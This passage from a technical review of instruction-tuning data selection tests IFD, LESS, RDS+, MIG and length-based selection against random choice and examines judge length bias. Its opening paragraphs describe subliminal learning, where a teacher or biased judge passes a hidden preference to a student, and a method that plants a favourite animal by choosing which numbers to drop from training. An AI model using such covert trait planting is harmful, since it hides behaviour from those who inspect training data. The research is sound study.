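Other evidence suggests that the effect is fragile. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a finding that the trait disappears when the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) differs between training and testing. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) lists several competing explanations, including that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model's weights. But a test for the teacher's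 exact trait can miss a transfer. In experiments with 30 favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often became more likely to name a colour related to the teacher's favourite.

Two results from late 2026 suggest that a teacher can pass on a trait through grading and selection, even if it writes none of the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote its own text and received only scores from a judge with a hidden preference. The student still acquired the preference, though the researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

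Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's favourite animal without using a teacher. They trained a model on lists of random numbers and estimated how much each number pushed it towards naming a particular animal, such as the elephant, as its favourite. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists, using those estimates to choose which numbers to leave out of the loss. The result is preliminary, and the numbers that worked best varied between models and even between training runs. Ordinary selection methods don't aim for a hidden preference like this, but a researcher couldn't rule one out by reading the selected examples.

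## Tests of selection methods against random choice

Drawing examples at random takes almost no computation, so a selection method has to beat it to be worth running. Most of the methods described so far beat random choice when their inventors tested them, usually on one dataset of 50,000 to 300,000 examples. Developers often train on much larger mixtures from many sources. When other researchers tried the methods on such mixtures, random choice was often as good or better. The clearest exceptions were some methods that look for examples similar to the target task.

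### Six methods against five random draws

Xia and colleagues tested six selection methods on two data pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has more than a million examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat has about 440,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT. The researchers used each method to select 10,000 examples and also made five random draws of the same size. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B on each selection.

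Two of the methods were IFD and a version of SelectIT that used only small models as raters. A third picked the examples with the highest total loss (cross-entropy). LESS compares the gradients of training examples with those of sample tasks. DiverseEvol repeatedly trains a model and adds the examples least similar to those already selected. ZIP looks for a set of examples that compresses poorly, because repetitive text compresses well.

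The table shows averages of six scores from five benchmarks: BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks), GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU, and strict and loose versions of IFEval.

| Selection | Llama 3, OpenHermes | Llama 3, WildChat | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Qwen2, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mean of five | 53.00 | 53.35 | 58.11 | 59.16 |
| Random, worst to best | 51.64–54.01 | 52.79–54.35 | 57.04–59.26 | 58.52–59.55 |
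| IFD | 48.69 | 53.08 | 55.13 | 57.43 |
| SelectIT | 51.79 | 51.15 | 57.99 | 58.72 |
| Cross-entropy | 47.59 | 54.10 | 54.02 | 60.39 |
| LESS | 50.79 | 53.52 | 55.50 | 53.81 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.45 | 52.06 | 59.58 | 59.70 |
| ZIP | 52.89 | 54.59 | 58.76 | 60.50 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that no method consistently beats random choice by a substantial margin. Their significance test gave a lowest p-value of 0.30, above the 0.05 threshold. But the test was very unlikely to find a significant difference. If it had compared a method's average with the five random averages, the p-value could not have fallen below 1/6, because a method no better than random choice would still rank first of the six one time in six.

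The published values match a different calculation. For DiverseEvol with Llama 3 on OpenHermes, the paper's p-value of 0.39 results from putting the method's six benchmark scores and their average in one group, and the same seven numbers from each of the five random draws in the other. The model scores about 43 on some benchmarks and about 63 on others, and pooling them lets these differences obscure any difference between the methods. Even a method that gained five points on every score would have a p-value of about 0.09.

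A simple count from the table is more informative. A method no different from random choice would beat all five draws in one comparison out of six, and lose to all five equally often. With 24 comparisons, that means about four of each. The methods beat all five draws five times and lost to all five ten times, so they did no better than chance at the top and worse at the bottom. (The paper prints identical Llama 3 scores on WildChat for LESS, IFD and SelectIT at 10,000 and 50,000 examples. This is probably a copying error, so those three entries are uncertain.)

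DiverseEvol with Qwen2 is the strongest evidence for selection in these results. It beat every random draw on both pools, and did so again when the researchers selected 50,000 examples. However, three of the four margins were under half a point. With Llama 3 on WildChat, DiverseEvol lost to every random draw at both sizes.

Some of the losses to random choice come from a single benchmark. With Qwen2 on OpenHermes, cross-entropy selection scored 55.04 on GSM8K, compared with about 82.6 for random choice. It was slightly ahead on the other five scores.

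The researchers also had to change several methods to fit the large pools. LESS is meant to find data for a particular task, but they gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool as its sample tasks. Its poor results here are therefore weak evidence of how well it works for its intended purpose.

### Teacher grades on a large pool

Xia and colleagues left out AlpaGasus, DEITA and other methods that rely on a stronger outside model, because grading a million examples would cost too much. Their results therefore don't show whether selecting examples by a stronger model's grades beats random choice at this scale.

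In *MIG*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from AlpaGasus's, later included DEITA in a similar test. They selected 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, an open mixture of 939,000, and averaged scores on nine benchmarks, giving equal weight to judged tests and tests with fixed answers.

| Selection | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.81 | 48.51 | 57.32 |
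| DEITA | 52.83 | 47.69 | 58.11 |
| #InsTag | 51.17 | 49.88 | 58.48 |
| MIG | 55.32 | 51.73 | 59.81 |

DEITA beat random selection by about a point with two student models and lost by about a point with Mistral. The loss comes from HumanEval, where Mistral scored 11.59 with DEITA's selection and 42.07 with random selection. The paper reports only one random result for each student model, so differences of about a point could be noise.

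The team's own method, MIG, had a larger lead of 2.5 to 3.5 points. It gives each example a quality score and a set of topic tags. Each selected example adds its score to its own tags and, to a lesser extent, to related tags. The more a tag has already received, the less another example adds to it, so MIG favors topics with less coverage so far. It can rank a good example on a rare topic above a better one on a common topic.

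### Searching 5.8 million examples

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues built a pool of 5.8 million examples from the full versions of the datasets behind Tülu 2, a hand-assembled mixture. Two of these datasets, Open Orca and FLAN, make up 87% of the pool, so they tried two kinds of random selection. The first draws from the whole pool, which means most of its examples come from those two datasets. The second, balanced version draws equally from every dataset until one runs out.

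Each method selected 326,000 examples, the size of the Tülu 2 mixture, and the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on each selection. They tested the models on MMLU, GSM8K, BBH, HumanEval, AlpacaEval and two reading-comprehension benchmarks, SQuAD and the multilingual TydiQA. The scores for random selection are means of three runs, and the others come from single runs. The third column below leaves out SQuAD.

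| Selection | Average of seven | Average without SQuAD | SQuAD | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, whole pool | 44.5 | 38.3 | 81.5 | 33.9 |
| Random, balanced | 47.5 | 40.8 | 87.9 | 43.2 |
| Highest perplexity | 36.6 | 29.3 | 80.3 | 5.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 41.3 | 33.8 | 86.2 | 20.7 |
| IFD | 35.7 | 38.9 | 17.0 | 57.4 |
| Hand-made Tülu 2 mixture | 49.5 | 43.2 | 86.9 | 54.4 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 44.5 | 89.0 | 45.6 |

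IFD has the lowest average in the table and the highest AlpacaEval score. SQuAD accounts for about 10 of the 12 points by which IFD trails balanced random choice, and without SQuAD the gap is less than two points. SQuAD measures word overlap with a short reference answer, and in pilot runs the researchers saw models lose points for correct answers that were too long. They added worked examples to the prompt to prevent this, but the IFD model may still have given conversational answers.

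The researchers attribute IFD's AlpacaEval score to its bias towards certain sources. It seems to have favoured ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, while high perplexity favoured FLAN, a collection of mostly older language tasks. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two sources, but only this reading fits the explanation.) The IFD model therefore learned to chat well but did poorly on tasks that require short, exact answers.

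### How RDS+ works

The best method, RDS+, starts with a query set, a small number of examples of the task that the student should learn. It runs each query and each pool example through Llama 2 7B and records the hidden states of the last layer, a list of numbers for each token. It then averages them into one list for the whole text:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

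Here hᵢ is the hidden state of token i, and L is the number of tokens. In a text of three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens get more weight because their hidden states draw on more of the text.

RDS+ compares every query with every pool example by cosine similarity. It then goes through the queries in turn, adding the most similar pool example for each to the training set until the set is full. For several tasks, it scores each pool example by its similarity to each task's closest query, then selects examples for the tasks in turn in the same way.

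The score was 50.9 when the tasks took turns picking examples, but 47.9 when the researchers averaged each example's similarities over all tasks and selected the examples with the highest averages. Pool examples tend to be more similar to GSM8K queries than to AlpacaEval queries, so GSM8K can dominate an average. Taking turns prevents this by giving each task an equal number of picks.

Unlike most of the other methods in the table, RDS+ also uses information about the tests. Its query sets contain 949 examples from the same benchmarks, ranging from 8 for GSM8K to 500 for SQuAD, though none are test questions. More than half of its lead over balanced random choice comes from GSM8K, where it scored 35.2 against 21.8. This lead is an advantage for someone who knows which tasks the model will face, but it doesn't show that RDS+ can select good examples in general.

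To test how much the queries matter, the researchers replaced them with examples from other sources. RDS+ averaged 47.8 with queries from WildChat, about the same as balanced random choice, and 50.4 with queries from Arena-Hard, the set of difficult user requests. They conclude that a high-quality query set leads to a selection that works on unseen tasks.

Their experiment on a larger version of the Tülu 3 pool contradicts that conclusion. They selected 939,000 of 4.8 million examples and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them.

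| Selection from Tülu 3 | Average of seven | SQuAD | TydiQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced | 74.7 | 87.4 | 68.8 | 72.4 |
| Official Tülu 3 mixture | 73.3 | 85.5 | 67.4 | 71.9 |
| RDS+, queries from the test tasks | 76.1 | 90.2 | 72.1 | 80.2 |
| RDS+, queries from Arena-Hard | 67.3 | 66.3 | 49.4 | 84.5 |

With Arena-Hard queries, RDS+ did much worse than random choice overall but had the best AlpacaEval score. Arena-Hard contains open-ended requests like those in AlpacaEval, and apparently few tasks like finding an answer in a passage. IFD had a very similar result on Tülu 2, although it scores examples in a completely different way. Both selections improved the chat scores but neglected short answers.

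RDS+ did not always beat random choice, even with suitable queries. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, tested it on a pool of two million examples and averaged scores on four benchmarks over five runs. With 70,000 selected examples, RDS+ scored 82.60 and random choice scored 82.58. With 100,000, RDS+ scored 82.28 and random choice scored 82.55. The pool's makers had already balanced its mix of data, which may have left little for selection to improve.

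Their own variant, CRDS-W, scored 83.96 with 70,000 examples, compared with 83.25 for the full pool. It transforms the hidden states so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which prevents a few dimensions from dominating every comparison. However, the scores could be inflated, because the paper describes the queries as the test questions themselves and the researchers report the better of two settings for the number of dimensions.

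### Comparing gradients with LESS

LESS also uses queries, but it compares gradients instead of hidden states. A gradient shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss. If training on example x moves the weights by −ηΓ(x), where η is the learning rate, the loss on query q changes by approximately

$$\Delta L(q) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L(q) \cdot \Gamma(x)$$

An example whose update points in the same direction as the query's gradient should make the model better at the query. LESS measures the cosine similarity between the update and the gradient at several points during a short training run and combines the results. To save memory, it trains only a LoRA add-on and compresses the gradients.

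The RDS+ paper tested LESS on a sample of 200,000 examples from its pool. Each method chose 10,000 examples for one task at a time. RDS+ averaged 46.4, LESS 44.2, and balanced random choice 42.2.

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) examined whether training examples closer to the queries predict better results. For each of five tasks, they sorted the Tülu 2 pool into ten groups by distance from the queries and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. With distances from LESS, training on closer groups consistently led to lower loss on the queries. With distances from RDS+ or an ordinary sentence-embedding model, training on closer groups often did not lower the loss, and for some tasks the farthest group gave the lowest loss.

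But lower loss did not always mean better answers. In the closest group, the sentence-embedding selection beat LESS on four of the five tasks, even though its loss on the queries was much higher. The ranking of methods also depended on the pool. When the researchers replaced Tülu 2 with the Dolci Instruct mixture, RDS+ and the sentence embeddings matched or beat LESS on the tasks themselves.

They then varied the number of selected examples from 500 to 10,000. Selection helped most with small sets, and random choice often caught up as the sets grew. This is partly inevitable, because any two selections from the same pool overlap more as they grow, and are identical once they include the whole pool.

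Nayak and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation, an upper limit on how much better the selection closest to the queries can do than a random one. The main term that depends on the number of examples, B, is proportional to

$$B^{-1/d}$$

where d is the number of dimensions in which the method compares examples. The term shrinks as B grows, but very slowly when d is large. With the paper's 8,192 dimensions, going from 500 to 10,000 examples lowers it by only 0.04%. The researchers note that the data may really vary in far fewer dimensions. With ten, the term would fall by about 26%. Even so, a lower limit on the possible advantage doesn't show that the actual advantage shrinks, so the experiments are better evidence for this than the formula.

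### Selection cost against training cost

A random selection leaves the whole computing budget for training, whereas most other methods must first run a model over the pool. Ivison and colleagues estimate that training costs 6N operations per token for a model with N parameters, and that reading a text without training costs 2N. They count 2,048 tokens per example and train for two epochs. With P examples in the pool and D in the selection, their estimates are

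$$\text{random} = 2 \cdot 2048 \cdot 6N \cdot D$$

$$\text{RDS+} = 2 \cdot 2048 \cdot 2N \cdot P + 2 \cdot 2048 \cdot 6N \cdot D$$

By these formulas, scoring three pool examples takes as much computation as training on one, so scoring all 5.8 million takes as much as training on 1.9 million. A developer who selects 10,000 examples this way uses nearly 200 times as much computation for selection as for training. The ratio of measured times is similar. Processing the 4.8 million examples of the Tülu 3 pool took 87 hours of GPU time, while training on 10,000 examples took about half an hour.

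With 326,000 examples, RDS+ takes as much computation as training on about 2.3 million random ones. From roughly this size upward, RDS+ selections did better than random ones for the same total computation. RDS+ came within 0.1 points of training on the whole pool with 326,000 examples and surpassed it with more than a million.

The break-even point may come earlier than that. The formula counts two passes over the pool for RDS+, but the method as described seems to need only one. A smaller model could also do the scoring. On a pool of 100,000 examples, the researchers selected data with eight models and trained eight students on each selection. Students trained on the 1.5B Qwen model's selection averaged 61.9, compared with 63.0 for Llama 2 7B's and 62.4 for Llama 2 70B's. A developer who trains several models on the same pool can also reuse the scores.

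LESS needs far more compute because it calculates gradients for the whole pool at three points in training. By the same estimates, this takes 1.5 times as much compute as training on the entire pool for two epochs, so the researchers did not run it on the 5.8 million examples. Nayak and colleagues found that a model with 135 million parameters could compute useful LESS scores for larger students, which greatly reduces the compute needed.

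Methods that select for diversity can also be slow. DiverseEvol took Xia and colleagues five to seven days to run on eight GPUs, and ZIP took about a week to pick 50,000 examples without GPUs.

### Difficulty scores and coverage

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger suggest that random choice succeeds because a random sample represents the whole pool, while difficult examples come from a narrow part of it.

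They tested five measures of difficulty:

- Perplexity is the model's surprise at the answer.
- Confidence is the average probability that the model gives the answer over several epochs of training. Low values count as difficult.
- Variability is how much that probability changes from epoch to epoch.
- Variance of gradients (VoG) is how much the gradients change during training.
- Pointwise V-usable information (PVI) is Ethayarajh and colleagues' comparison of a model trained on the full examples with one trained on the answers alone.

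The researchers selected between 1% and 75% of three multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations and trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the selections. Random choice was competitive throughout and often came first. VoG did best of the five methods on average, but variability did better on one dataset.

The researchers did not test IFD. They tested PVI, the most similar score, but without a cutoff, so it would rank mislabelled examples among the most difficult. IFD's cutoff at 1 would discard those examples. The results are therefore stronger evidence against difficulty scores in general than against IFD in particular.

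To measure coverage, the researchers represented each example by the untrained model's last hidden state and grouped the pool into clusters. They then compared the share of the pool in each cluster, Pⱼ, with the share of the selection, Qⱼ, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \log\frac{Q_j}{M_j}, \qquad M_j = \frac{P_j + Q_j}{2}$$

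Suppose a pool has two clusters of equal size. The divergence is 0 if a selection takes half its examples from each cluster, about 0.10 if 90% come from one cluster, and about 0.22 if all of them do. Because the result depends on the number of clusters, the researchers averaged it over many cluster counts and repeated the clustering ten times.

Random choice always had the lowest divergence from the pool. Across the six pairings of model and dataset, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so selections that resembled the pool more closely tended to produce more accurate models.

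Each correlation combines selections of very different sizes, so the results may support coverage less strongly than they seem to. A selection that contains 75% of the pool can't differ much from it, while one that contains 1% can come from a single cluster. Larger selections also tend to train better models. Size could therefore produce a strong negative correlation even if coverage had no effect. Correlations among selections of the same size would be better evidence. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown coverage to be the cause.

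Their second experiment tests selection against random choice more directly. To select 500 examples, their method divides the pool into 500 clusters and takes a random example from each. On the three multiple-choice datasets, it did about as well as random choice. The researchers expected this, because a random sample already covers a fairly uniform dataset well.

They then tried a sample of 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, which has many more kinds of task. The table shows OLMo 2 7B's average score across MMLU, BBH and HumanEval.

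| Selection | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 26.5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 47.7 | 47.1 |
| VoG | 45.7 | 46.7 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| Random | 46.4 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 49.3 | 49.1 |
| One per cluster | 46.9 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.4 |

The cluster method led random choice at four of the five sizes, by half a point to two points. The paper says that it outperformed all other methods on this pool, but random choice was ahead on HumanEval with 5% of the data, by 36.5 to 31.8, and on BBH with 15%. The HumanEval scores are also unstable. Random choice scored 36.5 with 5%, 31.1 with 10% and 36.4 with 15%. Overall, the results favour the cluster method, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

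Training on all 50,000 examples gave an average of 52.2, higher than any of the selections. The difference comes from HumanEval, on which the full set scored 45.9 and the best selection 40.2. On MMLU and BBH, the cluster method, using 500 to 2,500 examples, roughly matched the full set.

Xia and colleagues also concluded that diversity matters more than quality. They clustered OpenHermes and took the highest-scoring examples from each cluster instead of from the whole pool. This raised the cross-entropy method's average from 47.59 to 52.52 for Llama 3 and from 54.02 to 57.24 for Qwen2. But even with clustering, every scoring method they tried had an average below the mean of the random draws. Clustering made up much of the loss caused by selecting on scores, but it didn't show that the scores were useful. Similarly, Pandia and colleagues found that taking the example with the highest perplexity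 from each cluster was no better than taking a random one, and sometimes worse.

VoG, confidence and variability also require training a model on the full dataset before selection begins, and PVI requires training two, so choosing a subset for the same model saves no computation. The cluster method needs one pass over the data, which takes about a ninth of the computation needed to train on all of it for three epochs.

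### Why small tests favoured selection

Pool size may be one reason why methods that beat random choice in their original tests later lost to it. A method that selects the top 10,000 examples keeps 5% of a pool of 200,000 but 0.17% of a pool of 5.8 million. If unusual or faulty examples have the most extreme scores, they make up more of the 10,000 when the pool is larger. In the RDS+ experiments, IFD's average on single tasks fell from 38.7 to 35.8 when the pool grew from 200,000 to 5.8 million. RDS+ rose from 46.4 to 50.5, since a larger pool contains more examples that closely match the queries.

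Pool size can't fully explain this, though, because IFD already did worse than random choice with the pool of 200,000. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used an even smaller pool of 90,000 examples, 30,000 each from Alpaca, OpenHermes and the data used to test LESS. IFD did worse than random choice with all three students, scoring 15.0 against 18.8, 31.9 against 39.4 and 31.3 against 45.0. For the largest student, Qwen2.5-3B, most of the difference came from GSM8K, where IFD scored 21.2 and random choice scored 64.6.

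The mixture of sources probably matters more. In the original IFD experiments, the top 5% of Alpaca contained many requests for stories and explanations, but even the rejected examples were mostly short tasks of a similar style. In a mixed pool, some sources can score higher overall than others. If conversations score about 0.9 and maths solutions about 0.6, selecting the top 5% may exclude maths entirely, however good the solutions are. A random sample keeps some of every source that isn't very rare.

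Differences like these would explain why selection often damages one skill while leaving others intact. Scores on GSM8K, SQuAD and HumanEval each fell sharply in at least one of these experiments. This is less likely when a method selects examples for each task in turn, as RDS+ does, or gives less credit for topics it has already covered, as MIG does.

How much a selection method improves on random choice also depends on the quality of the pool. Alpaca contained many broken examples, so even a rough filter could improve it. Tülu 3 and similar mixtures have already been cleared of many obvious faults, so a method that mainly detects faults can improve them less.

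The early papers also used tests that favoured selection, relying heavily on open-ended prompts and a judge. IFD still did well on such tests in the larger studies. When the MIG experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on Tülu 3, IFD scored 40.8 on judged tests, compared with 39.4 for random choice, but 61.3 on tests with fixed answers, compared with 64.3 for random choice. Part of IFD's advantage on judged tests may reflect style, and Xia and colleagues found that choosing longer examples also worked well.

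A single random draw can also make a method look better than it is. Llama 3's HumanEval score ranged from 43.9 to 51.9 across the five draws from WildChat, so a method that scored 50 could beat random choice by about six points or trail it by about two, depending on the draw. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) used the worst of their random draws when they weighed performance against cost at 1,000 examples, and still considered random choice a reasonable and cost-effective option. They found that a method's success depended on the dataset, the number of examples and the benchmark, and that a change in any of these could make it do worse than random choice.

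Wu and colleagues also found that the best method depended on the student. The best single method was random choice for Llama 3.2 1B, a measure of variety in the instructions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and a comparison of neuron activations with the target tasks for Qwen2.5-3B. So they searched for combinations of filters, trying 15 for each student and keeping the best. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best combination averaged 42.2, compared with 39.4 for random examples and 40.0 for a random search through the same kinds of combination. But they chose it using the same benchmarks on which they reported its score, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

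## How answer length and style affect the scores and the judges

IFD tends to pick open-ended requests with long answers, and a teacher that rewrites a dataset usually makes its answers several times longer. In several experiments, students trained on the longest answers did about as well as students trained on examples chosen by a purpose-built score. Judges also tend to prefer long answers. A method can therefore score higher because the student learns more from longer training answers, or because the student then writes longer answers, which the judge prefers.

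### Training on the 1,000 longest answers

*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. With GPT-4 as judge, this model beat models trained on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT graded highest, and on LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples. It won 46.3% of the comparisons with the LIMA model and lost 28.3%, for a winning score of 1.18. ChatGPT had given most of the long examples only 3.5 out of 5, so AlpaGasus would have discarded them.

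The researchers repeated the experiment with 70,000 WizardLM examples and with OpenHermes. They also added models trained on 1,000 random examples and on the 1,000 examples with the shortest answers. PaLM-2, a Google model, judged the direct comparisons, and GPT-4 gave the MT-Bench scores.

| Pool | Longest against random, wins–ties–losses (%) | MT-Bench, shortest | MT-Bench, random | MT-Bench, longest |
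|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 72.1–18.0–9.9 | 1.78 | 3.74 | 3.96 |
| WizardLM | 39.7–29.1–31.2 | 2.34 | 4.03 | 4.27 |
| OpenHermes | 84.3–10.4–5.3 | 1.46 | 4.06 | 4.18 |

Very short answers clearly make poor training data. Training on the longest answers beats training on random ones by a very wide margin in two of the direct comparisons but by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on MT-Bench, which makes this advantage harder to interpret. A difference in length may affect a judge's verdict more when it compares two answers side by side than when it scores each alone, but the direct comparisons and MT-Bench also used different judges and questions.

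Zhao and colleagues call their checks "conclusive evidence" that length bias does not explain the results, but the checks vary in strength. In one, they made the competing models write at least 150 tokens per answer, which made the answers about as long as those of the model trained on long examples. The model trained on long examples still won, but forcing a model to continue after it has finished may make its answers worse. In another, they raised the limit on answer length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. Their best model's average answer grew from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, and its AlpacaEval score hardly changed. But 2,048 tokens is roughly 8,000 characters, so the higher limit affected only the few answers that ran on far too long.

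In a more convincing test with Mistral-7B, the researchers asked the model trained on all of Alpaca to write a certain number of paragraphs, which brought its average answer to 197 tokens. Both judges still preferred the model trained on the longest answers, which averaged 184 tokens. People also preferred the Llama model trained on the longest answers to the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71.0% of 425 votes. They were told to ignore length, but may not have managed to.

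One test prompt is a request for a five-day holiday plan in Switzerland. The plan from the model trained on all of Alpaca goes from Basel to Interlaken on both the first and fourth days. The plan from the model trained on the longest answers is better, with different places and activities each day, but it also recommends the "famous Meierihne cheese", which does not exist. Longer answers can be more useful and still contain more made-up facts, which a judge that rewards detail may miss.

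On benchmarks with fixed answers, models trained on the longest examples scored about as well as models trained on the examples ChatGPT graded highest. Both averaged around one point above the untuned base model, compared with 2.8 points for LIMA. The comparison with full Alpaca is also uneven, because the models trained on the small sets made 15 passes through the data with texts of up to 2,048 tokens, while the model trained on full Alpaca made three passes with a limit of 512.

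### Choosing by length from a large pool

Xia and colleagues also tested length on their two large pools, without a judge. They clustered each pool and selected examples from each cluster by token length. The table compares the results with their five random draws of the same size, using the same six-score average as before.

| Student and pool | Random, mean | Random, worst to best | Chosen by length |
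|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | 53.00 | 51.64–54.01 | 56.23 |
| Llama 3 8B, WildChat | 53.35 | 52.79–54.35 | 55.51 |
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 58.11 | 57.04–59.26 | 58.20 |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 59.16 | 58.52–59.55 | 58.58 |

Selecting by length beat every random draw and every other method on both pools for Llama 3, but it made no clear difference for Qwen2. Xia and colleagues conclude that long texts help weaker base models most. Llama 3 was weaker before training, averaging 43.24 against 52.90 for Qwen2, but two models are too few to establish the pattern. Xia and colleagues also describe selection by length as stable, but they report only one run for each pairing.

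Nearly two thirds of Llama 3's gain on OpenHermes comes from IFEval, which counts twice in the average. Some IFEval prompts require a minimum number of words, so a model that writes more may pass them more often. But with both pools, Llama 3 also gained about four points on the GSM8K maths problems, which are not scored on length. This gain is some of the best evidence that long examples can teach a student model more.

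Length can't be the only thing that matters. Selecting by total cross-entropy also favours long answers, because the loss adds up over tokens. Yet on OpenHermes it did worse than selecting by length, even when the selection also drew from each cluster. Many of the long answers with a high total loss may simply be hard to predict.

### Answer length relative to the prompt

A set of 1,000 long answers contains more text than a set of 1,000 random ones, so a student trained on it has more to learn from. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, removed this advantage by comparing sets with about the same total number of tokens. They tested four simple measures:

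- Length is the number of tokens in the prompt and answer together.
- Response ratio is the number of answer tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens.
- Semantic density is the average rarity of the answer's tokens in the dataset.
- Alignment is the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the answer.

For each measure, they sorted the examples from low to high and split them into three bins with equal numbers of tokens. They trained a separate model on each bin, using two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), for 48 runs in all. At 12 points in each run, they measured the model's perplexity on held-out examples and had Claude Sonnet 5 score its answers to 100 of them.

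Response ratio was the most reliable predictor. The bin with the highest ratios led to lower perplexity than the other two bins across the four pairings of model and dataset. Its judge scores were also toward the high end in all four, but the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Alignment looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle bin did better than the highest.

The overlap between the measures may explain this difference. On Natural Instructions, 48.7% of the examples with the highest response ratios were also in the highest alignment bin. On FLAN, only 20.0% were, and 49.2% were in the middle bin. Overlap does not explain the semantic density results, however. On FLAN, the highest density bin contained 52.5% of the high-ratio examples but did not give the lowest perplexity.

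Necula and colleagues then ran 24 more experiments to separate alignment from response ratio. When they removed the high-ratio examples from FLAN and sorted the rest by alignment, the middle bin lost its advantage for Qwen. When they removed the high-alignment examples and sorted the rest by response ratio, the results barely changed. Response ratio therefore seems to account for much of alignment's apparent value, not the other way round.

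But this result doesn't support Zhao and colleagues' case for long answers, because the high-ratio answers were still short. Their median length was 9 tokens on Natural Instructions and 24.5 on FLAN, compared with 1 and 3 in the other bins, while Alpaca answers average 65.5 tokens. On FLAN, 85.5% of the high-ratio examples were in the lowest bin for total length, because their prompts were short too. The ratio mostly separates kinds of task. In one high-ratio example, the model writes a positive restaurant review, and in a low-ratio one it reads a long review and answers "positive".

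The bins were also equal in total tokens, but not in answer tokens. At the median lengths, answers make up about 36% of a high-ratio FLAN example and less than 3% of the others. Since the student learns mainly from predicting the answer, the high-ratio bin gave it perhaps ten times as much to learn from in the same number of tokens. The researchers make a similar point when they attribute the result to "answer-dense supervision". Favouring high-ratio examples is useful when the computing budget is fixed, but bins with equal numbers of answer tokens would be needed to show that the examples themselves are better. If the perplexity is an average over all held-out answer tokens, it would also give more weight to long answers and favour models trained on them.

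The study used one random seed and a 10% sample of each dataset, and it covers only early training. Natural Instructions and FLAN are collections of language tasks, many with one-word answers. In chat data written by a teacher model, nearly every answer is at least a sentence long, so the ratio may matter much less there.

### Length bias in judges

Dubois and colleagues measured how length affects AlpacaEval scores by changing only the prompt given to the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be as concise as possible and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

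To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the predicted probability that the judge prefers m is

$$q = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The θ terms represent the general quality of the two models. The middle term is the effect of length, where ℓ is an answer's length, σ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is the strength of the effect. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γ, which may affect the two models differently. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

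Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 1, and one answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, so the predicted probability that the longer answer is preferred is 68%. Without the length term, it is 50%. The tanh function makes the effect level off, so doubling the extra length raises the uncorrected probability only to 72%.

After the correction, the concise, ordinary and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo had win rates of 41.9%, 50.0% and 51.6%. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase, measured on 38 models, falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

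The correction removes any benefit of length, even when a longer answer contains more useful information, and it doesn't adjust for lists, tone or other aspects of style. When a model's answers are nearly always much shorter than the baseline's, the regression has few examples of equal length, so the model's corrected score is partly an extrapolation. Developers can still exploit the correction. When the researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only the best ones of about the baseline's length, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 12.2%, even with a safeguard against this trick.

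### Win rates after rewriting

The uncorrected AlpacaEval scores in *Selective Reflection-Tuning* show why answer length matters for the methods in this literature. The table gives each model's average answer length in characters. AlpacaEval compared each model with text-davinci-003, whose answers averaged 307 characters.

| Model | Average length | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 396 | 26.46 |
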